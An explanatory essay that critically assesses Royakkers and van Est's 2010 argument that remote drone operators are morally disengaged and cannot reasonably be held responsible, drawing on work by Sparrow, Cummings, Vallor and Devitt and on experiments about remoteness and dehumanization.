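# Royakkers and van Est's "The Cubicle Warrior" and moral distance in drone warfare

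## The 2010 argument that drone operators cannot reasonably be held responsible

In *The cubicle warrior*, a 2010 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est argue that people who operate armed robots from behind a screen become morally detached from the killing, and so cannot reasonably be held responsible for their decisions. Royakkers is a Dutch ethicist of technology who has also held a post at the Netherlands Defence Academy, which trains the country's military officers. Van Est studies the social effects of new technology.

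Royakkers and van Est use "cubicle warrior" to mean a person who operates an armed military robot from behind a screen, far from the battlefield. In 2010 these were mainly the crews of two American aircraft, the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Robots at War* (2009), an excerpt from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*, the Predator took off from a base in the war zone, while a pilot and a sensor operator 7,500 miles away flew it by satellite from a converted trailer, usually at Nellis or Creech air force base in Nevada. It could stay in the air for up to 24 hours, and some Predators carried Hellfire missiles. Human control of a machine from a distance is called teleoperation. The aircraft could do some of its own navigating, but a person decided on every shot.

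### The responsibility problem

The debate that Royakkers and van Est joined owed much to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed in this case. The programmers, unless they were negligent, are not responsible for choices that the system learned to make for itself. It would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer for targets that the machine selected. The machine itself cannot be held responsible, because punishment requires a being that can suffer. Sparrow compared the case to child soldiers, who act independently enough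 to escape their commander's control but do not understand enough to bear the blame themselves.

Sparrow took this as a reason not to use such weapons at all. He argued that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy.

Sparrow accepted requiring a human to approve every shot as a solution for the "short-to-medium term", but he expected the pace of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to force humans out of the decision eventually. He also thought that a version of the problem arises even when humans make the final decision, if they depend on what a computer tells them, as does a fighter pilot whose display has already sorted the surrounding objects into friends and foes. Military lawyers also relied on human approval as a safeguard. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, wrote that traditional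 accountability holds as long as a "man is in the loop", meaning that a person approves each use of force.

Royakkers and van Est repeat Sparrow's solution but omit his time limit. They also doubt his premise that a war is just only if someone can answer for each death, since we do not usually decide whether an act is permissible by whether there will be someone to blame afterwards. They keep his question about who is responsible but apply it to the human operator, whom everyone else in the debate had treated as the solution, because they think the main difficulty lies with the operator.

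### The argument step by step

The core of the article reduces to six steps.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over their behaviour and its consequences. From this idea, which they take from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the authors draw two requirements. Under the voluntariness condition the agent must have acted freely and not under coercion. Under the knowledge condition the agent must have known, or should have known, the relevant facts about the act.
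2. The operator works in physical safety, feels no fear, and sees the war through an interface that resembles a computer game. Remote control has removed the blood and sweat of fighting and some of the tears.
3. This setting conditions the operator to dehumanize the enemy, that is, to see people as less than human. The operator concentrates on outcomes, such as hitting a blip on the screen, and loses sight of the means.
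4. Dehumanization is one mechanism of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the mental processes that switch off the guilt or self-censure that would normally restrain a harmful act. According to the US Army psychologist Dave Grossman, such disengagement lowers a soldier's inhibition against killing.
5. A morally disengaged operator does not reflect on decisions and is not fully aware of their consequences, so the knowledge condition fails.
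6. Nobody can therefore reasonably hold the operator responsible.

The argument that drone operators in 2010 could not reasonably be held responsible rests only on the knowledge condition. The voluntariness condition matters only for three developments that Royakkers and van Est expected to deepen the operators' disengagement: more abstract screen images, software that gives moral advice, and faster decisions.

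The part of step 4 that draws on Grossman depends on most soldiers having an inhibition against killing. The classic evidence is S. L. A. Marshall's claim that around 80 percent of American infantrymen in the Second World War, with the enemy in view, either did not fire or fired over the enemy's heads. Sharkey (2012) notes that Marshall's methods have been sharply criticized and the exact figure doubted, but that studies of other battles generally support the finding. This evidence makes the inhibition plausible but does not show whether a drone's video feed weakens it.

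In step 6, Royakkers and van Est grant that we can hold an operator responsible "in general" and deny only that we can "reasonably" do so. They do not define the contrast. They most likely mean that the operator holds the post where the decision is made, so an inquiry can always name somebody, but that whether the operator deserves blame depends on the two conditions. The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, draw a similar distinction between having a responsibility, as a captain has for her ship, and being morally responsible for what one has done. On this reading, the article makes a good point against Singer's lawyers, because a rule that a human must approve each shot ensures that someone can be named but leaves open whether that person is blameworthy.

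The article's conclusion is less fatalistic than the marionette in its subtitle suggests. Royakkers and van Est think operators could be responsible if they had "real control" and a vivid awareness of what is at stake. They ask for interfaces that convey the moral reality of a strike while still damping the strong emotions that lead to war crimes.

### The evidence behind it

Steps 2 to 5 are psychological claims, which the article supports mainly with two quotations from *Wired for War* and a few studies.

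The article attributes the first quotation to a young pilot who operates drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, citing pages 308–309 of Singer's book: "It's like a video game. It can get a little bloodthirsty." *Risks and Robots*, a later paper by Royakkers and his Defence Academy colleague Peter Olsthoorn, uses the same words but places the speaker in Qatar and cites page 332. According to the geographer Derek Gregory's *From a View to a Kill* (2011), senior commanders, mission controllers and military lawyers worked at the American air operations centre for the region, in Qatar, while the operators for most missions were in Nevada. The speaker may have flown drones, but the differing citations leave some doubt.

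The second quotation has a more serious problem, because the speaker was not a drone operator. The article attributes to "a cubicle warrior" the remark that he had expected killing to change his life, but that "killing people is like squashing an ant". The speaker was Steven Green, a 21-year-old infantry private, talking over dinner at a patrol base about 20 miles south of Baghdad. Andrew Tilghman, the reporter who took down his words, printed a fuller version in *Soldier’s words haunting now*, in which Green is talking about a man he had shot at a traffic checkpoint. The article's version has an ellipsis where Green mentions the shooting. Green's battalion was losing about one soldier a week, and he had recently lain across a dying sergeant on the front of a Humvee to stop him falling off.

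The article's most striking testimony about killing from a cubicle comes from a soldier who killed in person and in constant danger, which is the reverse of step 2. If anything, Green's words suggest that people can become numb to killing without a screen. His case also fits poorly with step 6, because a court held him responsible despite his indifference to killing. Three weeks after the interview, Green raped a 14-year-old girl and murdered her and her family, and he was serving five life sentences when he died, according to HeraldNet's *Soldier guilty in rape, burning of Iraqi girl is found hanged*.

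Other pilots have rejected the comparison with games. Swanson (2014), who belonged to the first group of Air Force pilots to fly armed Predators, wrote that killing a target "felt nothing like a video game" and that the image of the body had stayed with him for more than a decade. Blair and House, one of whom flew gunships over Iraq before moving to Predators, treat the comparison as a myth and describe how hard the work is on operators. A few accounts cannot settle the question either way. Almost two decades after the first armed Predator mission, *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a survey of public accounts by drone crews, found only a handful of airmen who had told their stories, and many of the other operators who spoke did so anonymously.

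The psychological studies are sounder, but none of the three sampled drone crews. Detert, Treviño and Sweitzer (2008), in *Moral disengagement in ethical decision making*, surveyed 307 business and education undergraduates in three waves. Alfred McAlister (2001) found that moral disengagement was associated with support for military attacks on Iraq and Yugoslavia. Karl Aquino and colleagues (2007) found that it was associated with choosing death over non-lethal options for the perpetrators of the September 11 attacks. Both of these studies measured opinions about how to treat an enemy, not participants' own use of weapons. McAlister could hardly have studied drone crews, since his article appeared in the same year as the first armed Predator strikes.

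The studies do support the second half of step 4, that morally disengaged people make harsher or less ethical choices. They have no bearing on steps 2 and 3, which need evidence that working at a screen in Nevada causes this disengagement.

### Ignorance that deserves blame

Even if the psychology were right, step 5 would still have a gap, because the knowledge condition changes during the article. At first it concerns what people "should know or can reasonably be expected to know", but when it is applied to the operator, it requires that he be "fully aware of the consequences of his decisions". An operator can fail the second test and still be blameworthy under the first. If a driver hits a pedestrian he didn't know was there because he was reading a text message, we blame him for not knowing. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, and no step in the article's argument deals with it.

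Talbert and Wolfendale examine the American military's habit of describing civilian deaths from drone strikes as "honest mistakes", as the Pentagon did after a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They hold that a person is open to blame when an action expresses too little moral regard for those it harms. This can include harm caused unknowingly, because the failure to notice the danger may itself come from a lack of concern. Even if a crew did not know civilians were present, one therefore has to ask whether anyone made a sufficient effort to find out.

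Talbert and Wolfendale propose a principle of the moral equality of non-combatants to determine how much effort is sufficient. Under this principle, military planners should take at least as much care over Afghan or Iraqi civilians as they would think appropriate if an enemy's operations put American civilians at risk. Talbert and Wolfendale conclude that, by this standard, few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes are mistakes that excuse the people involved.

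If they are right, steps 3 and 4 are reasons to blame the operator. Dehumanizing people means having too little regard for them, and on this account that lack of regard is what makes blame appropriate.

Royakkers and van Est could reply that the operator did not choose this attitude and that the system trained him into it. The philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy have defended a more general claim of this kind, that perpetrators of atrocities typically have an excuse because military training and culture can badly damage the capacity for moral judgment. Talbert and Wolfendale answer with the case of a torturer whom propaganda has convinced, through no fault of his own, that torture is permissible. His victim can still reasonably see contempt in what he does, and Talbert and Wolfendale think this is enough to blame him, wherever the contempt came from. The two sides disagree about whether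 the history of an attitude matters to blame. The 2010 argument depends on Doris and Murphy being right, and readers who find it unfair to blame someone for a character that others have shaped will lean towards their view.

The argument also depends on operators not grasping that the figures on the screen are people. An operator who knows they are people but does not much care is indifferent, not ignorant. The article's quotations show indifference at most, since a man who calls his work "bloodthirsty" knows that it hurts people. "The Cubicle Warrior" moves from indifference to ignorance by suggesting that operators may "subconsciously believe" they are playing a game, but it cites no study to support this.

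A requirement of full awareness would also excuse far too many people. The article opens by observing that fear, anger and vengefulness cloud the minds of soldiers in close combat. It cites a US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq said that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. By the test in step 5, a good many of those troops would escape responsibility too. A remote operator is in some respects better placed to know what he is doing because, as Singer points out, he is not watching his friends die and can take his time. Singer quotes Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch, who had observed Israeli drones circling possible targets in Lebanon for minutes or even hours before a decision to strike. Distance alone does not normally cancel responsibility either. Sparrow observes that when artillery shells land off target, the officer who decided to fire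 remains responsible.

### From some operators to all of them

"The Cubicle Warrior" also shifts from a claim about some operators to a claim about operators in general. It first warns that remote killing makes "some cubicle warriors" too relaxed, then says that the knowledge condition fails *if* depersonalization leads operators to think they are in a game. The next sentence drops the "if" and says that cubicle warriors in general can neither reliably identify their targets nor comprehend what happens to them. The evidence does not support so broad a claim. Detert and colleagues designed their study around six individual differences that they expected to raise or lower a person's moral disengagement, and drone crews presumably differ in these ways too. The argument can support only a claim about certain operators at certain moments. That is still a serious worry for an air force, but it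 does not justify excusing operators as a class.

The article's own remarks about stress also count against the argument. Citing reports of fatigue and strained family lives among Predator crews, Royakkers and van Est write that operators can suffer from what they see on screen, for instance when they watch a massacre they cannot stop or see civilians die through their own actions. Some of this suffering may be what psychologists call moral injury, lasting distress from having done, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Operators would not suffer in this way if they saw the people on screen only as blips. Royakkers and van Est call the stress "residual", as though it were what disengagement had failed to remove. The argument would still hold for operators who are numb when they fire and distressed afterwards, because the knowledge condition concerns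 the moment of decision, but the article offers no evidence on the timing of numbness and distress.

Gregory cites the article among critics who think that remote killing happens "seemingly without compunction", but he suspects a different problem. He argues that the video feeds make American crews feel close to the ground troops they are protecting, and that in Afghanistan this sense of proximity may be more dangerous than detachment. Such an operator has plenty of moral awareness but directs nearly all of it toward his own side. He seems to know he is in a war, so it would be natural to say that he should have taken more care over the other people on the screen.

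The operator also never works alone. By Gregory's count, keeping a single Predator or Reaper patrol going took 185 people, of whom 43 were at Creech and 83 processed and passed on the intelligence. Each of them might know only part of what mattered. Talbert and Wolfendale accept that a given individual in a strike may well not have known that civilians were in danger, but they do not conclude that nobody is to blame. Following the political scientist Neta Crawford, they distinguish genuine accidents from "systemic" collateral damage, which predictably recurs because of an organization's rules of engagement and choice of weapons. They would spread the blame for systemic damage across individuals and the institution. Royakkers and van Est set aside the responsibility of commanders and manufacturers early on to concentrate on the operator. If an operator really has been conditioned into ignorance,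 though, the obvious next question is whether the people who designed the console and wrote the rules are responsible.

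## From controlling a robot to monitoring it

Designers matter more in the second half of "The Cubicle Warrior", where Royakkers and van Est look ahead. In 2010 an operator gave the robot its tasks, checked how it carried them out and decided whether to fire. Royakkers and van Est expected the operator's job to shrink to monitoring the process and intervening only if something went wrong. They thought this would deepen moral disengagement and make it even harder to hold the operator responsible.

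### Believing that one lacks control

Royakkers and van Est connect monitoring to disengagement through locus of control, a psychological term for the extent to which people believe their actions determine outcomes. People who see a clear connection between what they do and what follows are more likely to take responsibility for it, while those who feel they have little control tend to go along with rules and decisions, even harmful ones. They infer that an operator who only monitors will go along with the machine.

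The main study they cite, by Detert and colleagues, gives this inference little support. It measured the general outlook of undergraduates, not the effect of a job. It also distinguished between the beliefs that outcomes depend on oneself, on powerful other people, or on chance. Only the belief in chance was associated with moral disengagement. An operator who defers to software presumably thinks the software is in charge, which is closer to a belief in powerful others.

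Royakkers and van Est then move from a belief about control to control itself. They conclude that we cannot reasonably hold an operator responsible if he "has no real control over the outcomes", because the robot is then making the decisions. Research on locus of control cannot show this, since it concerns what people believe about their control. An operator with a working veto may feel that his presence makes no difference and stop using the veto, but he still has control. Another operator may feel fully in charge although software has already selected what appears on his screen, and he may have an excuse under the knowledge condition.

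### "Photo shopping the war"

Royakkers and van Est name three developments that would turn operators into monitors. In one, which they call "photo shopping the war", interfaces would show abstract images instead of realistic video. Some people have proposed this because crews suffer stress from what they see on screen. It would be easy to do, since the camera already turns the scene into digital data that software can redraw. Royakkers and van Est expect that a redrawn enemy would look less human and that operators would become more numb. At the extreme, operators would kill real people while thinking they were destroying avatars in a game.

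An operator deceived in this way would have a complete excuse, and whoever deceived him would be to blame. But his excuse would be the deception, not the abstract images. An air traffic controller sees aircraft as labelled dots but knows there are people inside them. Likewise, an operator who saw enemies as red symbols would know what the symbols stood for. He might care less about the people they represented, which is a real danger that experiments can test, but he would not be ignorant. The step to full deception may be technologically minor, as Royakkers and van Est say, but an air force would also have to hide from its crews what their job was.

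Military software already contained a mild version of the idea. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Mary Cummings, a former fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, describes a mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful dog. She grants that one could defend the dog as a relief for stressed planners, but argues that making the planning of deaths more fun is the wrong way to reduce stress.

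### The moralization of technology

The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis proposed that we build moral rules into devices as well as teaching them to people. A simple example is a car that will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt. Royakkers and van Est apply this "moralization of technology" to the ethical governor, software that the American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed with US Army funding. The governor encodes prohibitions and obligations derived from the laws of war in mathematical form. Before a robot uses lethal force, the governor checks the planned action against these constraints and blocks any action that violates them. Royakkers and van Est imagine the governor checking a human operator too. It might warn him that the people on his screen are non-combatants, and later versions might block his orders.

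They object that an operator who follows such advice does what the software's designers wanted instead of choosing for himself. They also expect the governor to become a "moral buffer", Cummings's term for a layer of technology that lets people distance themselves from their actions, for instance by telling themselves that the computer decided. Cummings was writing about decision-support software in general and does not mention ethical governors. One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation, but Cummings fears that, because its recommendations have been consistently accurate, overworked staff may come to follow them by default and feel that the computer turned off the life support.

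Cummings distinguishes a moral buffer, which is an artifact or process, from the moral disengagement it can lead to in a person's mind. Her concept also presupposes that the user remains responsible. She describes the users of weapons interfaces as decision makers with authority, not subordinates following orders, and worries that buffers will let them avoid accountability. Royakkers and van Est use the same concept to question whether the operator is responsible at all.

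Their objection about freedom has another difficulty. The voluntariness condition excuses people who act under coercion. A governor that blocks a strike overrides the operator, but then he kills nobody. If it permits the strike, he is still free not to fire. It could force him to kill only if it could fire without his consent, and then the killing would not be his act.

### The speed of decisions

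Robots can combine information from more sources than a person can, and do it faster. Royakkers and van Est expect armed forces to use this to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. The operator will have to act immediately on an overly "clean" picture, in which software has already merged some data and discarded the rest. He will not know what went into the picture or how reliable it is, and he will have no way to double-check it. Royakkers and van Est conclude that he will have no control over his decision. In substance, they are arguing that the knowledge condition fails. This is the best of their three arguments, because this kind of ignorance does not depend on the operator's attitude.

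Their evidence for this is less convincing. They cite Ham and van den Bos's *The merits of unconscious processing of directly and indirectly obtained information* (2010) to show that people who must judge immediately are less accurate when their information is indirect. Royakkers and van Est count abstract images as indirect information and live video as direct. But in the study, "indirect" meant learned through communication rather than observed firsthand. Participants read about a legal case and judged who was guilty, and the study did not compare abstract images with video.

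Royakkers and van Est also cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed everyone aboard, as a sign that automated systems can push commanders into deciding too early. According to Cummings, the investigation blamed an inadequate and overly complex display. The controllers thought the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing away. The display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator, during combat. They were short of time, but a clearer display would have helped them.

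Cummings gives another case that fits the forecast better. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. The operators were already monitoring, in Royakkers and van Est's sense, seven years before the article appeared.

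### In, on and out of the loop

Royakkers and van Est (2015), in *A Literature Review on New Robotics*, restated the forecast in terms that had become common by then. A person in the loop approves each use of force, a person on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a person out of the loop takes no part in the individual decision. They saw military robotics moving from the first arrangement to the second and then the third, mainly because of cost, since remotely controlled aircraft need crews and a single operator might run many autonomous ones. They noted that the US Air Force assumed it could deploy fully autonomous combat aircraft by around 2050.

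Royakkers and van Est also describe a case in which the operator stays in the loop but knows very little. A former drone operator told The Intercept that the American military and the CIA often ordered strikes on the location of a suspect's mobile phone without confirming who was carrying it, and that innocent people had died as a result. A human approved these strikes, but the loop terms specify only who makes the final decision, not whether that person knows enough to make it well. In *War without humans*, an interview in Technologist, Royakkers said that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, but by his own earlier reasoning that rule is not enough.

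It is hard to tell how far armed systems have since moved towards supervision, and there appears to be no public count of weapons by type of human control. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, US Navy officer Alexander (2025) writes that lethal autonomous weapons introduce capabilities that may kill without final human judgment. He writes that their development "envisions" teams that combine machine precision with human awareness of the situation, which sounds more like a goal than a description of normal practice. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as accelerating a much older separation of those who use force from those who suffer it, which runs from long-range artillery through strategic bombing to precision weapons. Both works support the direction of the 2010 forecast, but neither shows how many operators now supervise weapons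 instead of approving each shot.

### A strike that the software permitted

Suppose an operator is watching a house through a drone's camera. An ethical governor checks the planned strike and reports that it is permitted. He fires, and the missile kills a family inside.

The operator controlled the last step, since he had been permitted but not ordered to strike and could have waited. He did not control how the software had classified the people in the house, how old its data were, or how programmers had turned the laws of war into code. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, point out that these laws need interpretation and an understanding of complex social situations. The governor's assessment could therefore be wrong even if the software worked as designed. The governor exists to block unlawful force, but it also approves a strike when it finds no violation. A busy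 operator could easily mistake that approval for a recommendation.

He knew that the missile would kill whoever was in the house, but he did not know about the family. Whether his ignorance excuses him depends on what he could have checked. If he had half an hour and clear video, he could have watched for children, asked the analysts which people had entered the house that morning, or asked what the software's verdict was based on. If he did none of this because the software had approved the strike, he used it as a moral buffer and deserves blame. If he had ten seconds and a symbol on a map, he could have checked almost nothing, so he would have a good excuse for not knowing about the family, though perhaps not for firing, since he could see how little he knew.

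The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus would also ask what the operator did before those ten seconds. As Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote him, an operator who lacks moral awareness must still take "adequate steps" to learn the facts he needs to assess the risks of automation. If he relies on a technology that endangers innocent people, he can be negligent and his ignorance culpable, even if he could not have discovered the mistake when he fired. Royakkers and Olsthoorn do not answer this argument, and they repeat the doubt about operators in their conclusion. One could answer that operators rarely choose their equipment. A junior officer can study the system's limits, report its errors and hold fire when in doubt, but his superiors decide whether to deploy it, so much of the negligence may be theirs.

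### Responsibility moves up the chain of command

Royakkers and Olsthoorn think that responsibility normally lies with commanders. They argued this in 2014 for remotely controlled robots and for autonomous robots that do not learn, and they extended it to learning robots in their 2018 chapter. Even when nobody controls the robot directly, someone has planned the operation, set the rules of engagement and sent the robot out. For learning robots, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, they adopt a proposal by the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens that a sufficiently senior officer can accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. If no officer is willing, the military should not deploy it. This is their answer to Sparrow's objection to blaming commanders.

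The proposal fits badly with what Royakkers and van Est say about operators. They let a commander accept responsibility for events he cannot foresee, yet they require an operator to have control and a clear awareness of what is at stake. If consent can replace foresight for the commander, it is not obvious why it cannot for the operator. Perhaps the difference is that a senior officer can refuse, while an operator is under orders.

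The claim about operators became more modest over the years. In 2015 Royakkers and van Est wrote only that it would become more difficult to hold an operator responsible, and Royakkers and Olsthoorn say that the criteria "might not always be met". The later versions are easier to defend because they allow us to judge each case by what the operator could have known. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* emphasizes institutions even more, attributing any accountability gap that AI creates to their deliberate or negligent choices.

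### Losing the practice of moral judgment

Shannon Vallor's *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) cites "The Cubicle Warrior" for the concern that automated warfare increases moral disengagement. Her own argument is about the effect on soldiers over a career. Following Aristotle, she holds that people acquire virtues such as courage and compassion through repeated practice. A soldier who no longer decides whom to attack, when, and with how much force loses that practice. Vallor calls this moral deskilling, by analogy with the machinists whose skills lost their value when factories automated.

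Keeping a human on the loop does not remove the risk. The supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to veto a decision, or may have to watch dozens or even hundreds of drones. Vallor argues that even with more time, a person can review a decision expertly only after making many similar ones, and nobody will have done so once machines make them all. She thinks this would be a loss even if the machines spared more civilians than soldiers do, because ideals of military virtue are part of what separates soldiers from mercenaries and criminals.

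Deskilling gives the 2010 conclusion better support than locus of control does. People's work partly determines what we can reasonably expect them to know. A supervisor who never learned to recognize a doubtful target is less to blame for missing one, and the military that put him in the post is more to blame. Vallor presents deskilling as a risk. She accepts that whether it happens is an empirical question and that computers have also freed many workers for more demanding tasks. She suggests that AI could even improve soldiers' moral skill by drawing their attention to morally important features of the battlefield or giving them feedback on their decisions.

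### How much should an operator see and feel?

Royakkers and van Est also look for a remedy in interface design. They adopt an idea from a later paper by Sparrow, an interface that is morally vivid but emotionally calming. They do not describe such an interface, and they admit that building one is "a real challenge". The two aims are hard to combine because the images that best convey a death are also likely to upset the person watching.

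Cummings gives more practical advice. She would limit automation to keep operators mentally engaged, even if this gives them more work. She would also involve as few people as possible in each decision, because people feel less responsible in groups. She reports that people in flight simulations wrongly deferred to automation less often when they had to justify their choices. If this holds for drone crews, telling them that nobody can reasonably hold them responsible would make the problem worse.

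The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt does not cite the 2010 article, but she offers a way to think about the balance it calls for. She treats moral engagement as an Aristotelian virtue between two vices. A disengaged operator feels too little responsibility, while an operator with a moral injury feels more than his part in a large targeting system warrants. Devitt leaves each country to decide how much of the harm operators should experience, but she considers it negligent to build AI systems without such a standard.

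She also warns that organizations may blame the person at the controls for failures they could do little to prevent. One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognize the woman as a pedestrian and sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. A year earlier the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Devitt thinks it was unrealistic to expect a lone monitor to stay alert for hundreds of miles. The driver could still have watched the road, so the case is a better argument for sharing the blame than for excusing her.

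Devitt suggests that AI could protect operators from moral injury by limiting how much disturbing footage each of them sees, or by spreading the footage across a team so that the team as a whole sees everything. This is close to "photo shopping the war", except that the operators need not be deceived about what they are doing. Limiting what each operator sees would do little harm to judgment after a strike, when a crew is assessing the damage, but before a strike it could hide details that would have made an operator hold fire.

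## What experiments show about distance, images and machine advice

When Royakkers and van Est wrote "The Cubicle Warrior", nobody had shown experimentally that people kill more readily from a distance. Psychologists cannot let volunteers kill people, so they have since used insects, game characters, money and simulated missiles instead. Each substitute tests a different part of the argument.

### Killing ladybugs by remote control

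The American psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues published the first such experiment in 2017. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they gave each of 317 undergraduates ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. They chose ladybugs because people often find them cute or lucky and might hesitate to kill them. The students had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. The machine was fake, and every insect survived. Some students sat two feet from the machine, and others operated it from another room by video link. The remote students chose to kill more. Half of them believed that the machine was on the other side of the country, but this made no significant difference. If the same holds for drone crews, being absent from the war zone matters more than the 7,500 miles between it and Nevada.

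Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment and got a different pattern. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to sit beside the machine or use the video link, and analysed the choices of 205 of them. The remote students killed about 7.0 ladybugs on average and the others about 6.4. A gap at least this large would appear by chance roughly one time in five if distance had no effect. But the remote students reported less negative emotion, averaging 5.1 on a nine-point scale against 5.9 for those beside the machine, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Rutchick's team had found the reverse, a significant difference in killing but not in negative emotion. Neither experiment demonstrates both effects, but the differences ran in the same direction both times, so remoteness may well have a modest influence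 on both feelings and behaviour.

Katz and colleagues also report an indirect effect on behaviour, in which remoteness reduced negative emotion and students with less negative emotion killed more insects. The link between emotion and killing is only a correlation. The students rated their feelings afterwards, so those who had killed many insects may have talked themselves into minding less.

The researchers also tried to find out why remoteness has an effect. They asked whether students had thought about the big picture or the details, whether the benefits outweighed the costs, how real and vivid the task felt, and how far away the machine and the insects seemed. Only the sense of distance differed significantly between the groups. This is awkward for step 5 of the 2010 argument, which depends on operators not grasping what they are doing. The remote students felt further from the ladybugs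 and less bad about killing them, but they did not find the killing significantly less real. The researchers excluded ten students for seeing through the fake, and only three of them were in the remote group.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that a ladybug is a poor stand-in for a person. Both groups were also safe, so the experiments cannot test the claim in step 2 that an operator's physical safety contributes to his detachment. The students had no reason to get to know their targets, whereas a drone crew may follow one man for hours. Katz and colleagues suggest that an operator who learns about a target's routines and relationships may come to see him differently.

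### Brain signals in a shooting game

Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016), in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, recorded the electrical brain activity of 30 volunteers to test whether distance affected it. The volunteers watched figures appear in a virtual desert. Half had to press a button to shoot soldiers while sparing civilians. The other half pressed the same button only to report seeing a soldier. Both groups saw the scene from the ground, with the figures about two metres away, and from above at a greater distance.

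Alpha waves, a brain rhythm that tends to weaken as visual attention rises, were weaker among the shooters in the ground-level view. The shooters' early response to the figures, about 150 milliseconds after they appeared, was stronger in that view. Neither difference was significant among the spotters. Petras and colleagues infer that the shooters were more alert at close range and interpret this as greater moral engagement.

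The moral interpretation is doubtful. Only the shooters heard a gunshot and watched the target fall, so the close view may simply have made the game more exciting for them. Petras and colleagues had initially chosen a later signal, the N2, to measure inner conflict. It was larger in the close view whether people were shooting or spotting, so it gave no evidence of conflict specific to shooting. Behaviour did not differ either. People responded in about 550 milliseconds from both viewpoints and made errors in fewer than 4 percent of trials. Everyone was looking at a screen, so the experiment compared two camera angles and did not test how remote killing differs from killing in person.

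A simulated drone mission gives some reason to think that people at a console still consider who will die. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (2021), Christen, Narvaez and colleagues had Air Force cadets and civilian students decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants became less willing to do so as the social "value" of the one person rose, especially on military missions. Favoring people of higher social value does not reflect well on the participants, but people who saw only blips would not have made that distinction.

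### Dehumanization and support for violence

Evidence on step 4, the claim that dehumanization makes killing easier, has grown considerably since 2010. In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) combined 120 studies with 128,022 participants. Many of these studies showed people a picture of human evolution, from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and asked them to place a group along it. The correlation with support for violence was 0.35 for dehumanization and 0.16 for dislike.

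Critics had argued that people who call their enemies animals are only expressing hatred. Landry and colleagues therefore estimated the effects of dehumanization and dislike together. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence, with a standardized coefficient of 0.30, while the coefficient for dislike fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Most older studies had measured dislike only as general coldness towards a group, so the researchers ran new surveys about hatred, disgust and contempt with 3,773 people in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the Palestinian diaspora and India. In all seven samples, people who dehumanized the other side more also supported extreme acts more strongly. In some surveys, these acts included executing prisoners and genocide. Of 1,180 respondents who had rated a group well below fully human, 59 percent said they meant it literally.

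Landry and colleagues also ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Some read an article and watched videos about Russian soldiers who regretted invading Ukraine or had disobeyed orders to advance, while a control group saw nothing. The material reduced both dehumanization of Russian soldiers and support for war crimes against them, each by a little under half a standard deviation. It also reduced dislike. The researchers estimated statistically that dehumanization accounted for more of the drop in support for war crimes than dislike did, but this method cannot establish that dehumanization changed first.

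These studies concern opinions about violence, and none varied the participants' distance from a target. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that screens themselves dehumanize, because the soldiers' remorse reached the participants through a screen. The content shown probably matters more than the fact that it appears on a screen.

Whether dehumanization makes killing easier may also depend on the motive. Rai (2017), in *Dehumanization Increases Instrumental Violence, but Not Moral Violence*, argues that dehumanizing victims helps people harm them for practical benefit, but not when they think the victims deserve it. On this account, people who want to punish an enemy need to see him as human enough to deserve blame and understand his suffering. In Rai's surveys, people who attributed less thought and feeling to the victims were more supportive of drone strikes that kill civilians,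 but not of strikes that kill terrorists.

Landry and colleagues did find a link for Islamic terrorists. They think such disagreements arise largely because researchers use "dehumanization" for both the open claim that a group is less than human and a subtler failure to notice that people have minds. Royakkers and van Est's operator, who concentrates on hitting a blip, fits the subtler kind better. If Rai is right about that kind, the main danger is to bystanders, since a crew could fully recognize their target's humanity and still give too little weight to the family next door.

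### Blurred faces

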